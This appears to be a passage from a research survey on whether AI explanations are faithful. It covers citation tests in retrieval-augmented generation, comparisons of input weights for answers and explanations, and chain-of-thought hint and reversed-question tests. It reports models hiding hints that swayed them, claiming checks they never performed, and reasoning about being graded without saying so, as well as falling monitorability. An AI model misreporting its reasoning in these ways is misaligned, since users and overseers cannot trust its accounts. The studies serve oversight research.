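Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, reproduced the test with that control. They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They copied four consecutive words from a cited sentence to the end of another passage, ran the model again, and checked whether the matching sentence in the new answer cited that passage. The effect of planting is

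P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted).

The second term depends on where the words go:

- For a relevant passage that the sentence did not cite, it is 0% by construction. Taking the planted words out restores the original prompt, and the model, which always picks the likeliest next word, will repeat its original answer.
- For a random passage taken from another question, the researchers had to measure it. The models cited such passages in 17 of 7,625 unplanted cases, or 0.2%.
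- For a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence, it is 100% if a citation anywhere in the answer counts, because the researchers chose the passage for being cited.

In the last case, the base model cited the planted passages 79% to 90% of the time. These rates alone don't show post-rationalization, because they are 10 to 21 points below the 100% control. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the matching sentence, the control fell to about zero and planting raised the citation rate by 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues say they looked for citations of the planted statement itself, so the 100% control doesn't necessarily discredit their 55% figure.

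In the main version of the test, which used relevant uncited passages, the effect for the base model was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia and RAGTruth uses other web text, but Khan and Bhuyan can't say whether that explains the difference.

These rates are far lower than 57%, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Command R+ can attach several citations to one statement, so it could add the planted passage and keep the original, while Qwen had to cite exactly one. Wallat and colleagues also counted only reruns in which the original statement reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all reruns.

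### Rewarding correct answers

Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same base model by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded an agent when its final answer matched a reference answer (R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search), but no part of the reward depended on citations. Khan and Bhuyan gave all four models the same passages and prompt. The table shows how often each model's citation moved to the planted passage.

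| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents improved significantly on the base model. The only significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search scored 3 points lower. The study was large enough to reliably detect a change of about 7 points, so it could have missed smaller improvements.

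It also tested the agents outside the setting they were trained for, in which they run their own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the rates are based on somewhat different sets of questions.

Khan and Bhuyan propose penalizing a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words. This would probably lower the rates in the table, but a model could learn to ignore stray fragments at the end of a passage and still cite passages that did not influence its answer.

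### Heath Ledger and the Batman cartoon

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the base model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 was a plot summary of "Christmas with the Joker", an episode of a Batman television series, and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4 instead, although passage 1 was still available and unchanged.

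The new citation is incorrect, since even with four extra words the summary doesn't say who plays the Joker in the film. It is good evidence that matching words can determine which passage the model cites. Khan and Bhuyan go further and say that the model cited a source it had not used. At least three accounts fit what happened:

- The model answered from memory both times and then looked for a passage with similar words. Both citations are unfaithful.
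- The model took the answer from passage 1 both times, and a separate matching process chose the citation. The original citation is then faithful under the three-part definition, even though a closer match could displace it.
- In the second run, the model copied its wording from passage 4. The planted words then did influence the answer, and the new citation fails only because the passage doesn't support it.

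Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a version of the last account. The planted words are in the passage, so the model may cite it because it was instructed to answer from the passages. They have not checked a sample of cases by hand to see how often this applies. Wallat and colleagues likewise say their test assumes that the inserted text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

The share of the original citations that were unfaithful could therefore be lower or much higher than the 14% planting effect, which Khan and Bhuyan describe as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. Cases like the second account could make the true share lower. It could be much higher because a model that answered every question from memory and then carefully found a passage to support each answer would show no planting effect, even though none of its citations would be faithful.

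### Changing the facts in the passages

A more direct way to test whether the passages influenced an answer is to change them. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

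For example, they changed the passages about the Seljuk Empire to give its date as 1866. The model still wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of the altered passages. In another case, it followed the altered text and wrote that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967.

Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify came from memory. Among the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers had citations, about the same as for answers from the passages. The rates depend heavily on how false the new date is, as two sizes of Qwen2.5 show:

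| Distance of the false date from the true one | 7B model: answers from memory | 14B model: answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects an absurd date may still have taken the true date from the passage in the original run, and relied on memory only when the altered passage looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test measures resistance to contradicting evidence, which indicates where an answer came from only when the false date is believable. The figures in the first row are therefore the best estimates of where the answers came from.

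They also found a mistake in an earlier version of their test, which had left the passages' titles unaltered. The model could still read the true date in the titles, and the 7B model's rate in that version was 18.7% instead of 8.2%.

The results weaken one argument for post-rationalization, that a model didn't need the passage because it already knew the answer. The 7B model could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, but when Abbas and colleagues altered the passages, it answered with the false value in 191 of those cases.

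This test can show whether the answer came from the passages or from the model's memory, but it can't show that the *cited* passage was the one that influenced the answer, because the researchers change the number in every passage that contains it.

Abbas and colleagues also ran an entailment classifier on the same answers. It did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check. That argument is sound for ordinary documents, but it doesn't explain this result, because once the numbers had been altered, no passage cited for an answer from memory contained the number in the answer. A good classifier should have caught those incorrect citations.

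### Removing the cited passage

Removing passages one at a time can show which ones matter to the answer. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model 200 questions that require facts from more than one document. They then removed one passage per question, choosing one the model had reported using where possible. The share of correct answers fell from 58.5% to 28.5%, so the passages the model named were often ones it needed.

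But redundant evidence can hide a passage's influence, as it did with the two positive phrases in the film review. For 51 questions, Jain and Vedam removed each of two supporting passages separately and then both together. For 13.7% of the questions, the answer changed only when they removed both. In one example, the model could identify the name of a book series from either of two articles.

A model's memory can also make up for a missing document. If a document about Germany's capital is removed, almost any language model will still answer "Berlin", whether or not it had read the answer there. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang et al., 2026) uses a removal test that would classify this document as non-influential. The test counts a piece of information as influential if the model gives the answer it points to when the information is present, and gives that answer in at most one of four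 attempts when it is removed. The paper notes that a non-influential result means only that no change in the answer was measured, and that the model may still have used the information internally.

Judged by that standard, models credit passages too readily. Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B passages that argued for wrong answers to science questions, and told it to end with a line naming whatever it had relied on. It often credited the passage even when it would have given the same answer without it. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on influential and non-influential passages, was 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. Training the model on its own answers, with the final line corrected according to the removal test, raised the score to between 0.77 and 0.84, although the training had not included these passages. Training on attribution therefore helped where rewarding correct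 answers had not, at least for this kind of statement.

Removal tests also need a sensible measure of change. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) presents an answer that cites exactly the right two documents. Its removal test found that one of the two had little influence and that seven uncited documents had a lot. The influence score runs from 0 to 1 and mostly counts changed words, and a document counts as influential if it scores at least the median for that question. The ten documents in this example averaged 0.97, so even the lowest must have scored about 0.65 or more. Removing any of them therefore changed most of the output, and the cited document was classed as having little influence only because it scored below the median.

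### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity as it writes a citation, but this tests faithfulness only if they compare that activity with evidence of whether the source influenced the answer. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the model's internal signals as it writes the source number. They labeled each citation by whether the source supported the statement, so the detector finds incorrect citations, not unfaithful ones.

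They found that correct citations came with stronger activity in the feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored knowledge. If that association holds, a model may draw on both memory and the passage rather than just one.

van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that decide whether to cite at all. They ran the model twice on a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activity from one run into the other, a method called activation patching, and measured whether the model became more inclined to follow its answer with an opening bracket or with a period.

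Copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could restore or remove the model's tendency to cite, even though the question was identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks a name in the question when the same name appears in the document. If the citation depended on how the model had found the answer, they expected the activity at the answer, "Kampala", to have one of the largest effects, but it did not.

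Amplifying the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and had a negligible effect on whether the answers were correct.

This makes the second account of the Heath Ledger case more credible, because it suggests that a model can choose its citation by a different process from the one it uses to find its answer. But van Dort and Heuss studied one model, mostly with a single document at a time, and did not trace the components that produce the answer. Their experiment shows that a fairly shallow process helps determine whether a citation appears. It does not show whether the document also influenced the answer.

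## Written explanations that draw on the same inputs as the answer

Researchers can test a citation by altering or removing the passage it names and seeing what happens. A self-explanation in ordinary prose often doesn't identify a specific part of the input to remove, but researchers can still ask which parts the model relied on while writing it. If the explanation describes how the model reached its answer, the words or pixels that mattered for the answer should also have mattered for the explanation.

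To check whether a written explanation draws on the same inputs as the answer, researchers compute a set of input weights for each and compare the two sets. Many papers call these weights relevance scores, so the claim that "relevance scores are necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness" can also mean that the weights must match for an explanation to be faithful, but a match doesn't prove that it is. Relevance in this sense doesn't measure whether anyone finds the explanation useful.

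### Breaking the answer and the explanation together

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, trained a small language model, T5, to produce an answer and an explanation in a single output. The tasks were answering commonsense questions (in two versions of the dataset) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers worried that a large network could learn to answer questions and to imitate human explanations as two separate skills.

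In their noise test, they added random numbers to the vectors that represent the input words and gradually increased the variance of the noise. If the noise damaged only the answers or only the explanations, the two could not be strongly connected. They measured an explanation's quality by how much it helped another model find the correct answer, which is close to simulatability.

Answers and explanations failed at about the same variance. On one version of the commonsense questions, both were stable up to a variance of 15. Accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. For example, when asked what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the model still answered "have fun" at 15 and gave a sensible explanation. At 20, it gave no valid answer and explained that "a hamburger is a hamburger".

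This is rather weak evidence of a connection, because noise that strong would probably also disrupt two unrelated networks given the same question. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, also object that the thresholds for calling the two responses similar were loosely defined.

The other test was a crossed version of ROAR, the procedure that deletes highly weighted words and retrains the model. Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to find the 10%, 20% or 30% of input words that mattered most to the explanation, masked them, retrained the model, and measured the accuracy of its answers. They also masked the words that mattered most to the answer and measured the quality of the explanations. On all three datasets, both kinds of masking did more damage than masking random words. Masking the words that mattered most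 to the explanation reduced answer accuracy less than masking the words that mattered most to the answer.

Random words are a weak control because many are words like "the" and "with". Almost anything a model writes about the hamburger question, even a French translation of it, will depend more on "hamburger" than on "the". Wiegreffe and colleagues call what they measured "necessary and not sufficient properties" of a faithful explanation.

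### Tennis rackets and a similarity score

The master's thesis *Benchmarking Faithfulness* compares the two sets of weights directly in a system that answers questions about images, where one module produces the answer and another writes the explanation. In one example, the system is given an image of people on a tennis court, correctly names the sport, and explains, "They are holding tennis rackets". The weights for the answer are high on the people and the net, but those for the explanation are high only on the rackets. The thesis concludes that the explanation is unfaithful, since the system might have answered "tennis" without any rackets.

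The weights come from Integrated Gradients, and the score for the text or the image is

(1 + cosine similarity of the two sets of weights) / 2.

Cosine similarity compares the proportions of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. A score of 1 means the proportions are identical, and 0.5 means the lists point in unrelated directions.

The thesis treats a reasoning process as some inputs and an operation on them. An explanation module that describes the answer module correctly on every input has to track whatever the answer module uses. If it relies on something the answer module ignored, or ignores something the answer module relied on, it will eventually get a case wrong. Faithfulness over many inputs should therefore produce similar weights.

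The reverse doesn't follow, because weights show how much a model relies on each input, not what it does with them. The thesis gives the example of two models that each receive a pair of numbers and put all their weight on the second. One outputs that number, while the other outputs −1 if it is zero and 1 otherwise.

Nevertheless, the thesis conjectures that if the weights are similar across a large dataset of non-trivial tasks, the explanation module is faithfully modeling the answer module. It conjectures this because there is no obvious way to construct a counterexample for complex tasks.

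### Adding two marks and comparing them

As a counterexample, suppose a school's model passes every student whose marks on two papers add up to at least 100. Its explanation module instead subtracts the second mark from the first and outputs either "the student did better on the first paper" or "the student did worse on the first paper".

| Module | What it computes | Weight of first mark | Weight of second mark |
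|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | First mark + second mark | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation | First mark − second mark | 1 | −1 |

If the weights record only the size of an effect, as those of Wiegreffe and colleagues do, the two modules match perfectly for every student, however many are tested. Yet the explanation is false, since a student with marks of 30 and 20 did better on the first paper and still fails.

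Keeping the minus sign solves this problem, because the cosine similarity of the two rows is then zero. But suppose the explanation module also adds the marks, and uses the total only to choose between two stock sentences, "the first paper was strong" for a pass and "the first paper was weak" for a fail. The weights then match, signs included, and a student with marks of 10 and 95 reads that the first paper was strong. This could still happen with a harder task if the choice of sentence depended on the same calculation as the answer.

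A defender of the conjecture could correctly reply that this explanation module does model the answer module, which is the conjecture's only claim. But people read the written explanation, not the module. The weights show what influenced the writing of the explanation, but they don't show whether its content is true.

An explanation module may also learn stock sentences. In the thesis, a module trained only on the predicted answers learned roughly one sentence per answer. For a photograph of someone riding a horse, it wrote, "A man cannot be sitting and standing at the same time."

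### Removing inputs from the explanation module

The thesis tested its score by changing the inputs to the explanation module. This module normally receives internal features from the answer module, plus the question and the predicted answer as text. The thesis predicted that explanations would be most faithful when the module received only the features and least faithful when it received only the text. The table gives the similarity of the text weights for two tasks: judging whether a sentence fits a photograph and answering questions about photographs. It also gives METEOR, which measures how closely an explanation's wording matches one written by a person. The thesis uses METEOR as a stand-in for people's ratings of the explanations.

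| Explanation module receives | Sentence task: similarity | Sentence task: METEOR | Question task: similarity | Question task: METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, question and answer | 0.524 | 19.24 | 0.637 | 20.56 |
| Features and answer | 0.571 | 19.33 | 0.547 | 20.93 |
| Features and question | 0.586 | 19.58 | 0.481 | 22.10 |
| Features only | 0.646 | 19.39 | 0.485 | 20.66 |
| Question and answer, no features | 0.450 | 19.15 | 0.599 | 21.63 |

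On the sentence task, the similarity scores followed the prediction, while METEOR hardly changed. The module in the last row had no access to the photograph, and its explanation for the horse rider example was that nobody can be in a diner and a restaurant at once. Its METEOR score was still almost the same as the others'.

The prediction failed on the question task, where the module without features had a higher similarity score than all three versions that had lost some other input. The thesis suggests that this dataset may be too small for its thousands of possible answers. The score also may not track faithfulness very well. For the image weights on the sentence task, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52, which is what unrelated weights would give. The thesis also adapted comprehensiveness and sufficiency to written explanations, and neither correlated with the similarity score.

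### Consistency without faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank developed CC-SHAP, a similar measure for language models. It estimates Shapley values by masking random sets of input words and recording how the probability of each output word changes. It then divides the values by the sum of their absolute sizes and averages them over the words of the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity between these averages and the values for the answer. For example, if three input words have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 for the answer and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the explanation, the score is about 0.20.

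They applied it to 11 models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For explanations written after the answer, the average scores ranged from −0.27 to 0.26, so the agreement was weak at best. Chat versions of the LLaMA 2 and Mistral models mostly scored higher than the versions without chat training.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and all the earlier tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's answers and explanations fit together, rather than faithfulness. A model could produce its answers and its explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree. A good result is also provisional, because an untried change to the input might reveal an inconsistency. They compare this kind of testing to a police interrogation, and say that a real faithfulness test would be more like a lie detector, which picks up internal signs that are hard to suppress.

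This objection is right about explanations that describe internal steps, but it is too strong for those that only make claims about outputs, because an evaluator can test those claims directly by changing the input and running the model again. The objection applies more to CC-SHAP than to such a test, because CC-SHAP doesn't check any claim in the explanation.

### Unreliable weights

Parcalabescu and Frank regard similar input weights for the answer and the explanation as necessary for faithfulness. This is doubtful even with perfect weights. The statement "Your age made no difference" may be faithful, but a model has to use the age field to write it, having given that field no weight in the answer.

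The condition is even weaker when the weights are imperfect. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* explicitly assumes that they are reliable. If they aren't, a faithful explanation can fail the comparison because of errors in either set of weights. An unfaithful explanation can also pass if the method makes the same error in both sets, as a heat-map method might if it highlights edges regardless of what the model does.

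*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) tested the Shapley-based weights that CC-SHAP uses. The researchers gave a small model pairs of statements, one sensible and one absurd, that differed in only a few words. Swapping those words changed the model's answer, so they would be expected to have high weights. In the swapped versions, the Shapley-based method gave them a higher average weight than the rest of the statement in only 12% of cases. Activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run into another, did so in nearly 95%.

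The comparison favors patching because, in this study, patching measured how well the original activity restored the answer after the researchers replaced those same words. The 12% is still a poor result, though Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that the changed words need not always have the highest weights.

They then built a faithfulness measure that compares, layer by layer, how patching affects the answer and the explanation. It can reverse CC-SHAP's rankings. On commonsense questions, CC-SHAP gave a 2-billion-parameter chat model 74 points and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family 15, while the patching measure gave them 25 and 37.

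Zaman and Srivastava included CC-SHAP in their tests on pairs of altered models, where guessing would identify the faithful explanation half the time. For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP identified the faithful one in 35% to 90% of pairs. Both extremes come from the task in which the models seem not to have adopted the altered facts. On the other three tasks the range was 47% to 56%, close to chance.

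### Larger studies, and two methods that disagree

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compared weights on a much larger scale, with over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models. For each multiple-choice question, the model wrote five explanations of its answer. The researchers measured the rank correlation between the weights for the answer and those for each explanation. On commonsense questions, the larger model's LIME weights had an average correlation of 0.18. The worst of the five explanations averaged 0.05 and the best 0.32.

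Agreement was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right, with the average correlations for right and wrong answers differing by at most 0.011 on any dataset. A small check suggests that agreement also had little to do with plausibility. Three annotators gave explanations from the original models an average of 2.92 out of 3 for plausibility, although the correlations were low.

The ranking of explanations depends heavily on the weighting method. When Admoni and colleagues ranked the same explanations with LIME and with a version of Integrated Gradients, the two methods agreed on the best one about 20% of the time. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree equally often, and would also have the same overlap among the top three (about 0.6), though Admoni and colleagues call the overall agreement between the rankings moderate.

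Admoni and colleagues also trained the models to prefer explanations whose weights matched the answer's. On the commonsense questions, this raised the larger model's average correlation from 0.18 to 0.21. The gains carried over to other datasets, but largely not to other weighting methods. Admoni and colleagues doubt that the models merely learned to exploit quirks of one method, because cosine similarity also improved even though they hadn't trained for it. This is weak evidence, since both measures use the same weights and would share their quirks.

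Tests that don't use input weights also give conflicting results. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) applied two other faithfulness metrics to self-explanations from four models, and the results conflicted for about half of the explanations. Some of the conflict comes from the cutoff, because they counted only the top quarter of scores on one metric as faithful.

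The removal test by Zhou and colleagues avoids the main weakness of comparing weights because it checks what the model states. A model passes if its final answer, which the user will see, mentions a piece of outside information, such as a user's suggestion, when the answer depends on it and doesn't mention it otherwise. The test works only when an explanation mentions something that researchers can remove, and many written explanations don't.

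## Reasoning that a language model writes before its answer

An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. Many language models also write step-by-step text, usually called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer because each new word depends on everything the model has written so far. There is therefore more reason to think it is faithful than an explanation written afterward, but researchers still have to test whether it is.

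### Why the text reads as an explanation

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that scientists still disagree about whether to call what happens when a model produces a chain of thought "reasoning". Developers train some models, known as reasoning models, to write long chains of thought because this improves their answers to hard problems. The text often reads like a person's rough work, restating the problem, trying an approach, correcting a mistake and reaching a conclusion. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, suspect that readers recognize such phrasing from human problem solving and infer that the answer is sound.

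Palod and colleagues also point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary instead of the full text. Even if the full text is faithful, the summary may leave out the part that mattered.

### The hint test

The best-known faithfulness test for reasoning text plants a cause and checks whether the text mentions it. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint that points to one of the options. Suppose a model answers B the first time. The second prompt adds that a professor believes the answer is C, and the model now answers C after several sentences on the merits of C. Only the hint has changed, so it very probably caused the switch. The researchers keep the cases in which the answer moved to the hint and calculate

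faithfulness rate = texts that acknowledge using the hint / answers that moved to the hint.

If the text argues for C and never mentions the professor, it counts as unfaithful, however sensible the argument is.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known results in April 2025, using six kinds of hint. As Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful texts tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long and detailed text is no sign that the model has mentioned everything. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates a little and then stopped helping. (The same kind of reward failed to improve the citations of search agents.)

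Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of the six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs total. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Across all models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that gave someone's opinion and 35.5% for "consistency" hints, which suggest that the model has already given a particular answer.

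Part of the rise from 39% to 89.9% within the DeepSeek family may come from the scoring, because deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint is often a matter of judgment. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that gave an opinion, chance-corrected agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, where 0 means no better than chance.

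A model's faithfulness rate on this test also depends on which hints are used. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Young also searched for keywords and found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it in the answer. A more mundane possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of what came before. Keywords are also a crude measure, since a text can mention the professor's opinion and then deny relying on it. Whatever the reason for the gap, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgments.

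### Leaving out a cause

The main objection to the hint test, made by Zaman and Srivastava (2025) in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, is that it confuses incomplete explanations with false ones. A chain of thought, like any explanation, has to leave out much of the computation behind it.

They offer three kinds of evidence:

- Other faithfulness metrics approved many of the texts that the hint test had rejected, more than half of them for some models.
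- When the researchers allowed the models more computation for producing text, the share of hints mentioned rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They conclude that tight length limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness.
- Hints sometimes affected the answer *through* the text, even when the text did not mention them.

The third finding is the most important. In the professor example, the hint might lead the model to write a stronger case for C, and that case might then lead it to answer C. The written steps would be part of how the model reached its answer, but they wouldn't show why it had started to favor C.

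The first finding is weaker because the same two researchers showed, in tests on altered models, that no existing metric reliably identifies the faithful explanation. The second is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that unfaithful texts were longer. Also, a user normally reads one text, written within the developer's limit, so an omission matters to that user even if a higher limit would have prevented it.

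Zaman and Srivastava are right that written steps can be true even if they don't mention the hint. But the omission is serious, because the hint test keeps only cases where the model would have answered differently without the hint. US lending rules don't allow this kind of omission in a refusal letter.

### Reversed questions

Another objection is that hints are artificial. Few real questions come with a professor's opinion attached, and a model might handle a planted hint differently from the usual influences on its answers. The test also uses only questions where a hint can change the model's answer, so a rate of 25% doesn't mean that three quarters of all the model's reasoning is unfaithful.

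In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) ask a model whether X is bigger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is bigger than X, without planting anything in the prompts. Answering "No" to both is a contradiction unless X and Y are equal, and the researchers removed pairs of questions for which "No" to both might be correct.

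For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that places on different continents aren't south of one another in any meaningful sense, and incorrectly answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%. Each explanation seems reasonable when read alone, but the model changed its standard for "south" between them.

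The full test used 4,834 pairs on subjects such as places, books and film release dates, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Its answers to all questions of that type leaned toward yes or toward no by at least 5 points.
3. The question it got wrong more often was one where the correct answer went against that leaning.

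The conditions are meant to detect a hidden preference for "yes" or "no" that the model then justifies. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning both did badly on the hint test and almost perfectly on the reversed-question test. These results don't conflict, because the two percentages are calculated over different sets of cases. The hint test counts only answers that a known cause has changed, while the reversed-question test counts every pair of questions, including the great majority where the model had no strong leaning that its reasoning could omit.

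The lowest rates are also too small to interpret, because Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous after filtering, and a rate of 0.04% is only two pairs. Earlier versions of the study, which used weaker filters, gave rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, so ambiguity had clearly inflated those results.

A contradiction doesn't prove that the model decided first and found reasons later. The wording of a question might affect which facts the model recalls, and each text could then be an accurate account of a different calculation. In about half of the unfaithful pairs for a typical model, the only problem was that the facts changed, such as a film's release date. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that, for a typical model, 18% of the unfaithful pairs had the same facts but different arguments, as with the river and the salt flat, so recall can't explain those.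 They also report that the models' internal activity partly revealed the leaning before the models had written any reasoning.

The test misses any unfaithfulness that doesn't produce a contradiction. A model that remembers which of two rivers is longer, but invents measurements to justify its answer, will pass if it invents them consistently. Arcuschin and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the internal computation. Passing may not even be necessary if different wording leads the model to recall different facts.

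### Text that the model needs

A model may need to write down intermediate results to solve a hard problem, but when it can answer a question immediately, the reasoning it writes may not contribute to the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a way to tell these cases apart. Researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and make the model answer immediately. If the model gives its final answer after only the first sentence, that answer was probably fixed before it wrote the rest. If the answer keeps changing until near the end, the later sentences affected it.

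According to the paper, reasoning written after the conclusion can accurately describe how the model reached it. Reasoning that shaped the conclusion can still be unfaithful, though in fewer ways.

Young credits Baker and colleagues with the more optimistic argument that reasoning text can be highly informative without perfectly matching the model's internal computation, as long as it correlates with the behavior that people want to detect. The argument is strongest when the model can't solve the problem without the text, because some of the information needed for the answer then has to pass through it.

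But the information may not be in the form that the words suggest. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models could produce correct answers even when the intermediate text meant nothing to a reader. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's chance of reaching the right answer as its text grew. Some jumps in this chance came at recognizable insights, but others were hard to interpret. Sometimes the model reached the right answer without first giving any relevant justification, in what the researchers call "lucky guesses".

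Models can write careless reasoning even on hard problems. Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates, and examined only the solutions with correct final answers. One problem was to find every positive whole number n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried a single example for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upward, though its text contains no such examination, and gave the correct answer, n = 1.

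This is harder to excuse as an incomplete explanation, because the model described work that it had not shown. When the researchers had models solve such problems again, 65% of the new solutions contained a similar shortcut, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. Each of the three developers' reasoning models took fewer of these shortcuts than the same developer's ordinary model.

### What developers report about newer models

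Most of the models in these studies are now old, and developers' reports on their 2026 models measure somewhat different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) found a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how well a reader of the text can tell what the model is doing. Incomplete text can still be monitorable if it reveals enough, so a fall in monitorability isn't the same as a fall in faithfulness, though both make the text a poorer guide to the model. OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from adversarial tests, so they are a poor estimate of how informative the text is in ordinary use.

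Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the models often reason about being graded and don't always put this into words. This resembles an unmentioned hint, though nobody planted it and it may not affect a given answer. The hint test checks for such an effect by comparing answers with and without the hint. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, which is a problem for readers even if the text is faithful.

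### How readers rate and use the text

Palod and colleagues asked people to judge answers they could not easily check. The participants were high school graduates, and the problems came from a very competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person saw eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. Some saw only the answers, while others also saw the reasoning text, a summary of it, or an explanation that a different model had written afterward. Each group had 25 people.

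| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated helpful for seeing how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Later argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Later arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

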